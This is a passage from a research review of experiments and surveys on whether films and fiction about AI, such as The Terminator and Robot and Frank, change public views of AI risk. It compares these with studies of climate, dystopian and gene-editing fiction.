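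The films may have affected the campaign most before it began. In 2009 a group of scientists and philosophers founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which asked humanitarian disarmament organisations for help. Carpenter says the organisations refused because they worried that people would dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood-style fears. They may have had other reasons too, and her account relies partly on what campaigners told her. But if she is right, the fear of ridicule helped to delay the campaign until 2013, six years after scientists first raised the alarm.

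## What happens when people are shown AI films or images in an experiment?

Randomly assigning people to watch a film avoids the self-selection that weakens the surveys, but few researchers have done this with AI fiction. In these experiments, a gentle film about a robot gave viewers a clearer idea of what such robots do, and a short story made a strange-looking robot seem less eerie. Pictures of Skynet and Ultron alone had no detectable effect on Americans' support for AI. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a film about hostile AI changes how likely, how bad or how near people think an AI disaster is.

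### A film about a robot carer

In *Meaning Through Fiction* (2016), Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch one of two full-length films. In *Robot and Frank* (2012), an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his service robot. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), three journalists set out to interview the inventor of a time machine, and robots play no part.

The control film was a good match. Both films are little-known science fiction set in the near future, last just under an hour and a half, and had the same rating on IMDb. Viewers also found them equally absorbing, at about 5.2 on a seven-point scale, so any difference between the groups was unlikely to come from one film being duller. The team excluded nine people who had skipped the follow-up or already knew one of the films, leaving 56 with an average age of 21.

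The students answered questions about robots that care for elderly people straight after the film, and again online about 16 days later. The team measured how clear an idea they had of these robots by asking how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, with statements such as "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people". People who had watched *Robot and Frank* scored one point higher than the others, a standardised effect size (d) of about 1.2. After 16 days the gap was still 0.97 points.

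Media effects are rarely this large, and the question people were asked helps explain this one. People who had just spent 89 minutes watching a robot help an elderly man could naturally name some chores. The film taught them something, and they remembered it two weeks later. The result fits David Kirby's idea that films show audiences a working prototype, but it doesn't show that the film persuaded anyone that such robots were good, bad or dangerous.

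### Indirect and total effects

Appel and colleagues also expected the film to make people more willing to use a robot carer for themselves or a relative. They argued that people dislike a new technology when they can't connect it with anything they know, and that a story gives them that connection. The film would give viewers a clearer idea of the robot, which would help them see it as compatible with their own values and so make them more willing to use one.

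The simplest test is the total effect, the difference in willingness between the two groups. It was 0.16 points on a five-point scale, which could easily arise by chance (p = .54), and 0.12 points after two weeks (p = .65).

The team instead reported a significant indirect effect, which is the part of a difference that a statistical model assigns to a particular chain of steps. It is usually calculated by multiplying the steps together. The film raised clarity by 1.00 point. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 more points of personal connection to the robots, and each point of connection went with 0.79 more points of willingness. The indirect effect was therefore 1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79, or 0.30 points.

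An indirect effect can be larger than the total effect if another effect runs in the opposite direction. The total is the film's direct effect plus its effects along every chain in the model, so subtracting the known effects from the total gives the combined effect of the remaining chains.

| Effect of the film on willingness to use a robot carer | Straight after | 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Through clarity and then connection | 0.30 | 0.32 |
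| Direct | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Through the other chains (by subtraction) | −0.17 | −0.22 |
| Total | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The other chains therefore cancelled more than half of the gain. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a technology may also put people off it. For example, someone who learns exactly what a robot carer does may decide they don't want one.

The positive chain is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers randomised only the film, not how clear an idea people had or how connected they felt, so the second and third steps are correlations. A student who already liked the idea of robot carers might find it easier to name chores, feel more connected to the robots and be more willing to use one, which could produce the same results. The questions about connection and willingness also overlap. One asks whether using service robots for elderly people fits your principles,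 and another asks whether you can imagine using one when you are old.

The lack of a statistically significant total effect also doesn't show that the film left willingness unchanged. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.75 standard deviations or larger. The 95% confidence interval for the total effect runs from about −0.34 to 0.66 points, so the film could have made people moderately more willing or slightly less willing. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect a total effect.

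The experiment provides little evidence about the effects of *The Terminator*, since the robot in *Robot and Frank* is a friend. The team expects that films that portray technology as a dangerous result of human hubris might have more negative effects.

In his South African master's dissertation, *Portrayals and Perceptions of Cinematic Artificial Intelligence*, Dorfling (2020) surveyed viewers of *I, Robot* (2004), in which robots try to overthrow humanity, and *Chappie* (2015), whose hero is a friendly robot. Their attitudes changed immediately after the film, but the change didn't last, and the films had little effect on their fears and expectations. Dorfling concluded that viewers used the films to picture ideas about AI that they had picked up elsewhere. Because both films are about robots, he had no comparison group that had watched something unrelated. Kumar and Rukmini (2024), in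 *Technology, the latent conqueror*, also used science fiction films in an experimental study, but they studied awareness of technological determinism, the idea that technology drives social change, rather than AI risk.

### A story before meeting a robot

People often find a robot unsettling when it looks almost human, an effect the roboticist Masahiro Mori called the uncanny valley. Mara and Appel, in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), tested whether a story could weaken this feeling. In their experiment, 75 people met a humanlike robot called Telenoid at the Ars Electronica Center, a technology museum in Austria.

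Before the meeting, the researchers randomly gave each person a short story with the robot Telenoid as the main character, a factual leaflet about it, or nothing to read. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie, more humanlike and more appealing than the other two groups did. OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2015), a summary on a website about the psychology of fiction, adds that the robot's operator didn't know what each participant had read, so the operator couldn't have treated the story readers more warmly.

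The leaflet makes this a better design than a comparison with nothing. If people had relaxed only because they knew what to expect, the leaflet should have relaxed them too. But the three groups had only about 25 people each. A difference between two groups of that size has to be nearly 0.6 standard deviations to be significant, so the real effect may be much smaller than the one in the study.

Telenoid is also an odd stand-in for AI because it is a puppet-sized device that transmits a human operator's voice, facial expressions and gestures, so the people in the museum were talking to another person. Whether a machine looks creepy is also a separate question from whether it could escape human control.

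In these experiments, people's reactions changed towards something very close to what they had just seen or read about, and a study of real AI found a similar limit. In April 2023, when many people had little or no experience of chatbots, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues had some of their 220 participants talk briefly with one. Their paper, *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, reports that the conversation didn't change how people felt about AI in general. A short story about one robot might well leave those general feelings unchanged too, but Mara and Appel didn't set out to test that.

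### Pictures of Skynet and Ultron

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger experiment, which used pictures of hostile AIs from films. It was part of a March 2020 survey of 1,936 American adults that became the first round of Brewer and colleagues' panel. Everyone read a short definition of AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned what else each person read and which pictures they saw.

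Some people read that AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems (the social progress statement). Others read that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity" (the Pandora's box statement). The rest read both statements or neither. One group saw pictures of an Amazon smart speaker and the Siri logo, another saw two real personal robots, a third saw the Skynet logo with a Terminator robot and Ultron, and a fourth saw no pictures. The statements and pictures made 16 combinations, with about 120 people in each.

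Everyone then answered the panel's three questions about support for AI, which the team averaged into a score from 0 to 4. People who read the progress statement scored 2.59, and people who read the Pandora's box statement, which was about the end of humanity, scored 2.41. The difference was small but significant (d = .17). People who read no statement scored 2.50, which was not significantly different from either group.

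The pictures made no significant difference on their own. The team doesn't report the average score for each set of pictures, but its analysis of variance, which divides the differences in people's scores between their possible sources, limits how far apart those averages could be. People who saw Skynet and Ultron can't have differed on average from people who saw no picture by more than about 0.12 points, or roughly an eighth of a standard deviation. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. This is good evidence that a glimpse of a famous killer robot has little effect on support for AI.

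The combination of pictures and words did have a small effect. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the progress statement and saw the smart speaker and the Siri logo. It was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the Pandora's box statement and saw Skynet and Ultron. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people needed a matching statement to know what to conclude from the pictures.

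The half-point gap between 2.70 and 2.22 is the largest between any two of the 16 combinations of text and pictures, and it reflects the effects of both. A fairer comparison is between people who all read the Pandora's box statement. If the pictures were spread evenly, about 139 of those 490 people saw Skynet and Ultron. The other 351 must have averaged about 2.48 for the whole group to average 2.41. Among people who had just read a warning, support was therefore about a quarter of a point lower, or nearly 0.3 standard deviations, for those who saw the hostile pictures. In the other three text groups, these pictures can have lowered support only slightly, if at all.

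This result is some evidence against the dismissal effect. If pictures of Skynet made warnings about AI look silly, people who saw them beside a warning should have been less affected by it and supported AI more, but they supported it less. However, the team didn't ask whether anyone believed the warning, and a person could find it far-fetched and still be put off AI by the pictures. The interaction also needs confirming in new data. Brewer and colleagues later relied on it when they predicted that people who follow technology news would interpret science fiction more favourably.

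Two still pictures also convey much less than a film. They remind people of a story without telling it, so the experiment tests priming, and only among people who recognise the characters. Similarly, in Young and Carpenter's survey on autonomous weapons, reminding Americans of killer-robot films had no significant effect on the sample as a whole.

### Warnings in news articles

For *From Skynet to Siri*, her master's thesis at the University of Delaware, Obozintsev (2018) randomly gave 176 students one of four versions of a *New York Times* article about software that recognises emotions. The versions described the software's benefits, its dangers, both or neither. She then asked the students, who took part in March 2018, how worried they were that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, a fear that people associate with *The Terminator*.

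The article had no significant effect on that worry, or on how safe the students thought AI was. This isn't surprising, because the dangers it described were insurers raising fees for depressed customers and employers reprimanding bored staff, which students could believe in without becoming more afraid of extinction. Obozintsev also did not check whether the students had read the article.

Her only significant finding was that students who read about both the benefits and the dangers felt more enthusiastic and hopeful. But she ran more than 30 tests at the 5% level, which would produce one or two significant results by chance even if the article had no effect.

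Most of the students already linked AI with danger, whichever version they read. Obozintsev asked what came to mind when they heard about AI, and their answers included "Robot apocalypse" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies". She suggests that these associations may be so ingrained that one more negative article adds nothing. However, she had just asked them how worried and afraid they felt, which may have brought the dangers to mind. In the national survey of March 2020, which asked for people's first thoughts about AI, only 13% mentioned a danger.

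In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used stronger material and far more people. They ran three experiments on the online platform Prolific between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and opening sentences about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing similar across groups.

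The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Those increases are 7% and 6% of the scale. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the shift was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the scale, and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

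It isn't clear which belief this changed, because the capability question asked how likely it was that AI would cause a harm "or be capable of causing" it. Someone might think that AI is capable of destroying humanity but almost certainly won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. For existential risks, their article reports clear effects only on the original question, which combined likelihood and capability.

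The headlines about extinction also didn't consistently make people care less about everyday harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was almost significant after correction. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher. All groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. News stories about extinction therefore don't seem to cause the distraction that Cave and colleagues feared from images of armed robots, though a film might hold people's attention more than five headlines do.

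The experiments also suggest how many people a film study would need. If answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, a shift of 0.28 is a d of about 0.25. Researchers would need about 250 people in each group, roughly nine times as many as watched *Robot and Frank*, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. A film could have a larger effect than the five headlines because it lasts longer and may be more moving, or a smaller one because its audience knows the story is invented.

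### A talk about extinction

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a larger change of opinion, but the study had no control group. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed counterarguments with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and then took questions. The audience answered an anonymous survey before and after the event.

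Participants estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies develop it largely without outside intervention. Among the 89 people whose two surveys the researchers could match, the median answer rose from 50% to 70%. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven probability bands, so it could only jump from the middle of one band to the middle of another. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same band both times.

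People who already knew the subject changed their answers least. Of the 15 who said they had heard a little about the arguments before, nine gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none went up and two went down. This fits Appel and colleagues' expectation that stories have more effect on people who don't yet have a clear idea of a technology. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and by then an hour of argument might have changed how much people thought they had known.

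The audience was unusual even before the talk, when its median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 in answer to a similar question that didn't include the assumption about outside intervention. People who go to hear a speaker whose book title predicts everyone's death probably already agree with him or are more open to his argument than most people.

About 180 people attended, and 40 of them answered only the first survey. If some of those 40 left early because they found the talk unconvincing, the matched answers overstate its effect. People may also have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even in an anonymous survey. Soares, as the speaker, had an interest in the result. A control group, such as the audience of a talk on another subject who answered the same questions twice, would have shown how much answers change without this talk.

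The result still makes it plausible that a sustained argument changes people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe, at least for an evening and mostly among newcomers. It gives no reason to think that a film does the same, because Soares presented his claims as true and answered objections, while a film's audience is only asked to imagine the events.

### What no experiment has measured

Fiction could affect several beliefs and attitudes about AI, and the experiments with fiction have covered few of them.

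| Belief or attitude | Studies using AI or robot fiction | Studies using other material |
|---|---|---|
| How likely an AI catastrophe is | None | Hoes and Gilardi; Kestin and Soares (no control group) |
| How bad it would be | None | Hoes and Gilardi |
| How soon it would come | None | None |
| Worry that AI threatens humanity | None | Obozintsev |
| Support for AI or for a ban | Bingaman and colleagues, with still pictures | Bingaman and colleagues, with short statements |
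| How seriously people take a later warning | None | None |

The outcome in the top row matters most for the alarm effect. Horstmann and Krämer found a link between remembering threatening film robots and expecting real ones to become a threat, but Bingaman and colleagues measured only how hostile film AIs affected support for AI, where the surveys find little link. If they had also asked how likely AI was to turn on humans, their experiment could have shown whether the pictures caused any of that expectation.

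Nobody has tested the dismissal effect directly either. The result for Skynet beside a Pandora's box statement is the nearest thing.

Another gap is whether any effects last. Appel and colleagues questioned people again after two weeks, while Bingaman's team measured opinions within minutes. No one has followed viewers of a hostile-AI film long enough to tell a lasting belief from a passing mood.

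The experiments with AI fiction predate ChatGPT, except perhaps Kumar and Rukmini's. Students who had never encountered a service robot learned what one was from *Robot and Frank*. Most people now have some experience of AI, and Appel and colleagues expected films to do less to clarify a technology for people who already know it. But few people have any experience of an AI that escapes human control, so a film could still give most viewers their first clear picture of one.

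## What do films about other technologies and dangers show?

Researchers haven't yet tested whether a film about hostile AI makes a disaster seem more likely, but they have asked a similar question about a film on climate change. After seeing it, British viewers were more worried about climate change but less likely to expect it in their lifetimes. Studies of stories about oppressive governments, gene editing and mind uploading also give some idea of how large an effect an AI film might have and which beliefs it could change.

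### A climate disaster at the cinema

In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down a major current in the North Atlantic. Politicians ignore a scientist's warnings, a tidal wave floods Manhattan and a new ice age begins. *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) estimates that between 70 and 100 million people had seen the film by mid-September 2004. Some climate scientists had feared that it would trivialise the subject and lead the public to dismiss it, while others had hoped it would raise concern. People make similar predictions about how *The Terminator* affects public views of AI risk.

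The American evidence seems to show clearly that the film *The Day After Tomorrow* alarmed its viewers. Leiserowitz's article of the same name reports three national surveys, conducted a week before the film's release, three weeks after and four months after. Of the people who had seen it, 83% were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. Viewers were also more likely to believe that warming could stop the Gulf Stream or bring on an ice age, as it does in the film. They were more worried and more supportive of climate policy even after Leiserowitz controlled for demographic and political differences.

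People who already worried about the climate may have been more likely to see the film, and Leiserowitz's controls may not have removed that difference. Even if the film caused the whole 11-point gap, it would have raised national concern by only about one point, because about 10% of Americans saw it in the cinema. Leiserowitz concludes that a film can have social impact "at scale", which is true if he means millions of viewers, but not if he means a large shift in public opinion. His article reports no results from the four-month survey he ran to look for long-term effects.

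Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, questioned the same people before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*, rather than comparing viewers with non-viewers. In June 2004 they approached people who had just bought a ticket for the film in a cinema foyer in Norwich, England, and gave them almost identical questionnaires just before and straight after it. Of the 404 who started, 301 completed both. Only 5% said they had come because they were interested in climate or environmental films, while 74% had liked the trailer, so in Norwich at least the film didn't draw mainly environmentalists.

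Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, a small but statistically significant increase of about 0.2 standard deviations. About 26% of viewers became more concerned, 12% became less concerned and 61% did not change their answer. The average was already close to the top of the scale, so many viewers had little room to become more concerned.

The film seems to have made viewers more worried about the environment in general. They also became more concerned about radioactive waste and the loss of biodiversity, neither of which is central to the plot. Their concern about terrorism, AIDS, poverty and genetically modified food didn't change significantly. If a film about killer robots had a similar effect, it might also make people more worried about data privacy or nuclear power, and a researcher who asked only about AI would miss this.

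### More worried, but less convinced

In the same Norwich survey, people rated how likely they were to experience climate change in their lifetime, from 1 ("absolutely impossible") to 8 ("absolutely certain"). The average fell from 5.55 before the film to 5.32 after. The fall, about 0.14 standard deviations, was statistically significant but smaller than the rise in concern.

Lowe and colleagues overstate this finding in their abstract, where they write that the film reduced viewers' belief in the likelihood of extreme events. The before-and-after figures are about experiencing any climate change at all. For sudden climate change like the film's, they give only the average rating after the film, 4.34 out of 8, which is close to the middle of the scale.

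Reusswig and colleagues found a similar fall in a larger survey. They questioned 1,118 cinema visitors in six German cities before and after the film, and the visitors thought climate change less probable afterwards. However, the film made them more willing to act and to call for political action. The researchers think the film surprised viewers, who had pictured slow, distant warming and instead saw an abrupt ice age.

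This is the best evidence that a film can make a real danger seem less likely, which is part of the dismissal effect. But the British and German viewers who judged the danger less probable also worried more or became readier to act, rather than becoming indifferent as the dismissal effect would suggest.

Lowe and colleagues think the estimates fell because viewers regarded the extreme events in the film as science fiction, and so as less likely. In focus groups a month later, some participants couldn't tell how much of the science was real. One complained that "you didn't know exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started" and said the film would have had a stronger impact if he had known. Several trusted the BBC more than Hollywood and said they would have taken the same story more seriously as a BBC production.

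The film may also have changed what people thought the question meant. Someone who has just watched Manhattan freeze may take "climate change" to mean a sudden catastrophe, and rate it as less likely than the gradual warming they had in mind before the film. In that case, their expectations about the real climate might not have changed. The same problem could affect a question about "AI taking over" if people answer it after a film about robot soldiers.

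Neither study had a comparison group that watched another film, so some people may have changed their answers just because they were asked the same question twice in an evening. But the fall appeared in two countries, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### How long the effect lasted

The only evidence from Norwich about lasting effects comes from 11 people who took part in the three focus groups a month after the film. They had volunteered to come back and talk about the film, so they were probably more interested in it than the typical viewer, but most said their sense of urgency had faded as daily life took over. One had started to recycle more, and another had wanted to do something but didn't know what.

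Straight after the film, 44% of the Norwich viewers said they would try to do more about climate change than they were already doing. Only 4% thought there was no point in doing anything. The team reports no matching figures from beforehand, so these answers don't show that the film made people more willing to act. People may also say they will help the environment because it sounds good.

Another participant in the focus groups said that *28 Days Later*, a film about a zombie-like plague, had left them wondering for about a month how they would protect their family, though they presumably didn't expect such a plague to happen. A film can stay on someone's mind without changing what they think will happen, and answers to a question about worry might reflect this kind of preoccupation.

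Hart and Leiserowitz tracked visits to six websites about global warming between April and June 2004. Traffic was higher from 10 days before the release of *The Day After Tomorrow* until 19 days after it. Because the rise began before the public could see the film, trailers and news coverage must have caused at least part of it. A pollster who found a similar rise in concern after an AI film would have trouble separating the effect of the story from the effect of its publicity.

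### Dystopias and rebellion

Experiments with *The Hunger Games* come closer to random assignment. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction, which is set in dark imagined societies where powerful elites typically mistreat people who then rebel. The participants were 272 adults from an online workplace and about 700 people of college age. One group read a passage from a *Hunger Games* novel and watched scenes from the film. Others saw different material or nothing.

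Participants then used a slider running from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable" to rate five actions people might take against a government they see as unjust. The table gives average scores out of 100 from the three experiments combined, based on 550 people.

| Action | No story | *The Hunger Games* |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 |
| Damaging property | 28 | 34 |
| Cyber-attacks | 30 | 34 |
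| Violent protest | 21 | 27 |
| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 |

Clips from *The Hunger Games* raised acceptance of violent protest and armed rebellion by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Viewers became a little less opposed to violence, but their answers were still closer to "never" than to "always".

Jones and Paris also tested whether violence on screen or real news could produce the same effect. In the second experiment, some people watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which have no dystopian politics, and their support for violent action didn't rise significantly. In the third, some people read and watched real news about the Thai protests of 2013 and 2014, in which the government used tear gas and water cannons on crowds. The researchers write on Good Authority that the news had little effect, and they conclude that fiction is sometimes more powerful than real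 events.

The third experiment is weaker than that summary suggests. Support for violent protest and for armed rebellion was only five points higher after *The Hunger Games* than among people who saw nothing, and neither difference was significant. The gaps with the news group were slightly larger, at seven and six points, but only the first was significant at the usual 5% level. That result came from a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction and so makes significance easier to reach. With about 78 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show that fiction had more effect than news.

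The clips changed what people found acceptable more than what they expected to happen. In the third experiment, people who had seen *The Hunger Games* rated violent action as only slightly more effective against injustice than people who had seen nothing did (41 against 38 out of 100), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The film presents rebellion as right, and viewers moved towards that moral judgement. Viewers of *Terminator 2*, whose heroes break the law to destroy dangerous research, might similarly come to find such sabotage easier to justify without thinking an AI disaster any more likely.

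Trust in politicians didn't fall after *The Hunger Games*, although dystopian fiction is also supposed to make people cynical. Trust averaged 39 out of 100 after the story and 37 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. Intentions to take part in politics didn't fall either. A gloomy story doesn't necessarily make people gloomier about everything it criticises, so a film with an evil AI may not turn people against AI.

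Many participants already knew *The Hunger Games*, much as most people know *The Terminator*. Those who had read or seen it before were more accepting of violence whatever they saw in the experiment, though this could be because people who accept violence are more likely to choose such stories. The clips did not have a clearly smaller effect on them than on newcomers. The estimated effect on their support for violent action was larger, but the difference was too uncertain to rely on. This is modest evidence that a familiar story can still affect people when they see it again, at least for a few minutes.

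### Gene editing, mind uploading and terraforming

Surveys about other technologies suggest that science-fiction viewers expect both more benefits and more harms from a technology. YouGov questioned a representative sample of 1,600 American adults about human gene editing between December 2016 and January 2017. People who paid more attention to science-fiction films and series thought gene editing was more likely to cure diseases and bring other benefits, but also more likely to cause unintended health problems, discrimination and other harms. These links held after the researchers controlled for age, education, knowledge of genetics, attention to science news, religion and politics.

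Attention to science fiction had no overall link with a separate measure of concern, which included statements such as that gene editing "messes with nature". If the researchers had measured only that, they might have concluded that science fiction doesn't matter. The American panel on AI found almost no link between viewing and support, but it could have missed an effect in the same way. A viewer who sees both more promise and more danger in AI may end up supporting it about as much as someone who sees little of either.

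The pattern also has more ordinary explanations. Science fiction fans may spend more time thinking about new technology, and so find it easier to imagine any outcome. Some people also tend to pick high numbers on every scale, so they would report a lot of attention to science fiction, large benefits and large risks even if fiction had no influence on them.

The result for concern depended on politics. Conservatives who paid more attention to science fiction were less negative about gene editing than other conservatives, while liberals who paid more attention were more negative than other liberals. Cultivation researchers call this mainstreaming, in which heavy viewers from different groups come to hold similar views. The team found no such convergence between more and less religious people, or between people who defer to scientists and people who don't.

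In February 2024, the survey firm Qualtrics questioned 1,015 American adults about two technologies that exist only in theory. Mind uploading would copy a human mind into a computer, and terraforming would make other planets habitable. Science fiction has shown disturbing versions of both. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, for example, a copied mind is repeatedly electrocuted.

People who watched science fiction more often were nevertheless more in favour of mind uploading and terraforming. Each step up in viewing frequency went with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading on a scale from 0 to 4, and 0.16 points more for terraforming. The least and most frequent viewers therefore differed by about 0.9 points on mind uploading, or two-thirds of a standard deviation. In Brewer and colleagues' AI survey, which used a similar scale, each step went with only 0.04 points more support.

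People who felt more absorbed in science fiction also thought both technologies were more likely to become reality. This fits David Kirby's idea that a film can make an invention seem feasible even when the story is frightening. It could also be that people who already find such ideas exciting watch more science fiction and enjoy it more. Following science news predicted support for both technologies at least as strongly as viewing did, so a general interest in science may explain some of the link. The survey didn't measure enthusiasm for technology directly.

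The measure of absorption is also flawed. The team asked only people who watched science fiction at least a few times a month how immersed they felt, and gave everyone else a score of zero. A higher score therefore partly reflects watching the genre regularly, so the survey can't cleanly separate the effect of absorption from the effect of watching.

### Would an AI film do the same?

The climate and dystopia studies suggest that one film can move an attitude by about 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations straight away. There is no obvious reason an AI film should have a much larger effect. The Norwich focus groups suggest that much of any added worry would fade within weeks, though 11 participants are too few to estimate how much.

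It is harder to say whether an AI film would also make people think a disaster less likely. *The Day After Tomorrow* exaggerated a danger that scientists were already describing, so viewers could compare the film with what they had heard elsewhere and decide that it went too far. In 2004 few people had a comparable picture of advanced AI, so a film about it might have raised their estimate of the danger. People who now read regular news about AI have more to compare a film with, as the Norwich viewers did, so the fall in perceived likelihood may be more relevant to AI today than it would have been then.

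Viewers of climate films also knew of things they could do, such as recycling, driving less and saving energy, although 15% said they would like to act but didn't know enough. People worried by an AI film have no equally familiar response. They might stop using a chatbot or support a new law, but neither follows as easily from the plot of *The Terminator*. An AI film could therefore raise concern as much as *The Day After Tomorrow* did but have less effect on what people intend to do.

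Another difference is that both Leiserowitz and Lowe's team studied a new film during the publicity around its release, while most of the claims about *The Terminator* concern a film that people may have seen decades ago. A new AI film would be a fairer comparison, especially one whose makers said it was based on science, as the makers of *The Day After Tomorrow* did.

The gene-editing and mind-uploading surveys measured viewing habits, not the effect of a story, so they are a poor guide to what any one film would do. They are more useful for deciding what to ask. Combining benefits and risks into one score would have hidden the gene-editing survey's finding that science-fiction viewers expected more of both. Researchers studying an AI film should ask separately about benefits and dangers, and should describe the danger in enough detail that people have the same event in mind before and after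 the film.

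## Does The Terminator make AI danger seem fanciful?

Many people find *The Terminator* unrealistic, and it comes to mind easily when researchers ask them to imagine AI going wrong. But when one survey asked people why they disagreed with a warning about extinction, only about 3% mentioned science fiction.

### Why some researchers object to the film

Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures program at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other threats to humanity. "Every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it," she says of the institute's early work on AI risk in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, told the journalist Danny Fortson that he won't give an interview until the publication agrees not to use a Terminator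 picture. Fortson admitted that a recent review of Russell's book had appeared beside one anyway.

Russell gives an example of the dismissal effect in the BBC's *Nine Things You Should Know About AI*. He objects that the film makes people think autonomous weapons are science fiction, when "you can buy them today".

Javorsky objects instead that people imagine a powerful AI with a "Machiavellian soul", although real systems have no malevolence. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) makes a similar point about the robot uprising in *Terminator*, and notes that serious writers on the subject emphasise AI that is indifferent to people, not hostile. In one of Russell's examples, an AI told to cure cancer gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments faster. Someone who learned from the film to expect a dangerous AI to hate humans might see no hatred in today's software and conclude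 that it is safe, even if the film had not made AI danger seem like fantasy.

Others think a familiar story helps people understand the danger. *The Singularity Controversy* also says that some science fiction has contributed greatly to our understanding of AI's behaviour and risks. Russell himself released a film with the Future of Life Institute in 2017, *Slaughterbots*, in which swarms of tiny armed drones hunt down student protesters and members of Congress.

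*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where a resemblance to fiction seems to have strengthened an objection. When New York's police acquired robot dogs in 2020, the machines reminded many residents of "Metalhead", a *Black Mirror* episode in which similar robots hunt people. City council members mentioned the resemblance when they denounced the dogs, and the contract was cancelled in April 2021. The episode may not have caused the cancellation, but the comparison clearly didn't expose the critics to ridicule.

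*The Terminator* can make real warnings about AI less credible only if people regard the film as fantasy, think of it when they encounter the warnings, and believe the warnings less as a result. Each step could fail. Someone might find the film absurd but never think of it while reading about AI, or think of it and take the warning just as seriously.

### Do people think the film is unrealistic?

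Nader and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans, with quotas to match the population by age, education and gender. Asked about the portrayal of AI in the *Terminator* films, 35% called it realistic, 49% called it unrealistic, and the rest weren't sure. For *The Matrix*, 29% said realistic and 51% unrealistic. The file of answers, which Baker, Scott and Toprac (2021) deposited under almost the same title as the paper, is dated 10 April 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

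Stories about machines turning on people can seem realistic, though. *I, Robot*, whose robots also rebel, was rated realistic by 51% of people and unrealistic by 29%. *Black Mirror* was rated the most realistic, at 57% to 28%. Some people may have rated *The Terminator* less realistic because of its time travel, although the question was about AI. The paper doesn't specify whether people rated only the titles they had seen.

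Before the survey, Nader and colleagues held focus groups with film and computer science students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin. They showed participants clips from *Terminator 2*, described Skynet and asked whether worrying about such an apocalypse was justified. Only one participant thought doomsday scenarios like this were realistic. That person suggested that a superintelligent AI that was "extremely stupid in another way" might destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. This participant found the film's version unrealistic but still took seriously a danger close to the one Russell describes.

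*Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* (Lammons, Silkens and colleagues, 2023) reports on three online group discussions about AI among 17 members of the public who advise health researchers. One British participant had first learned of AI from "movies like Arnold Schwarzenegger", which "represented to me that [it] is a fantasy world". This is close to the claim that *The Terminator* makes AI danger seem fanciful, but the remark is about AI in general, not about warnings of its dangers. The paper quotes it as an example of popular culture causing fear or confusion, though the speaker doesn't mention fear. It is also one person's memory, and that person was interested enough in real AI to join the discussion.

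### Does finding films realistic go with fear of a takeover?

Nader and colleagues also asked whether entertainment media represent AI realistically, and compared the answers with what people thought AI could do. The first two columns below are percentages of the people in their published counts. The last column covers people not included in those counts, most of whom presumably gave a neutral answer. It was calculated by subtracting the counts from the survey's totals.

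| Belief about AI | Media realistic (455 people) | Media unrealistic (175) | Everyone else (592) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% | 43% |
| It can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% | 37% |
| It can take over the world | 24% | 19% | 15% |

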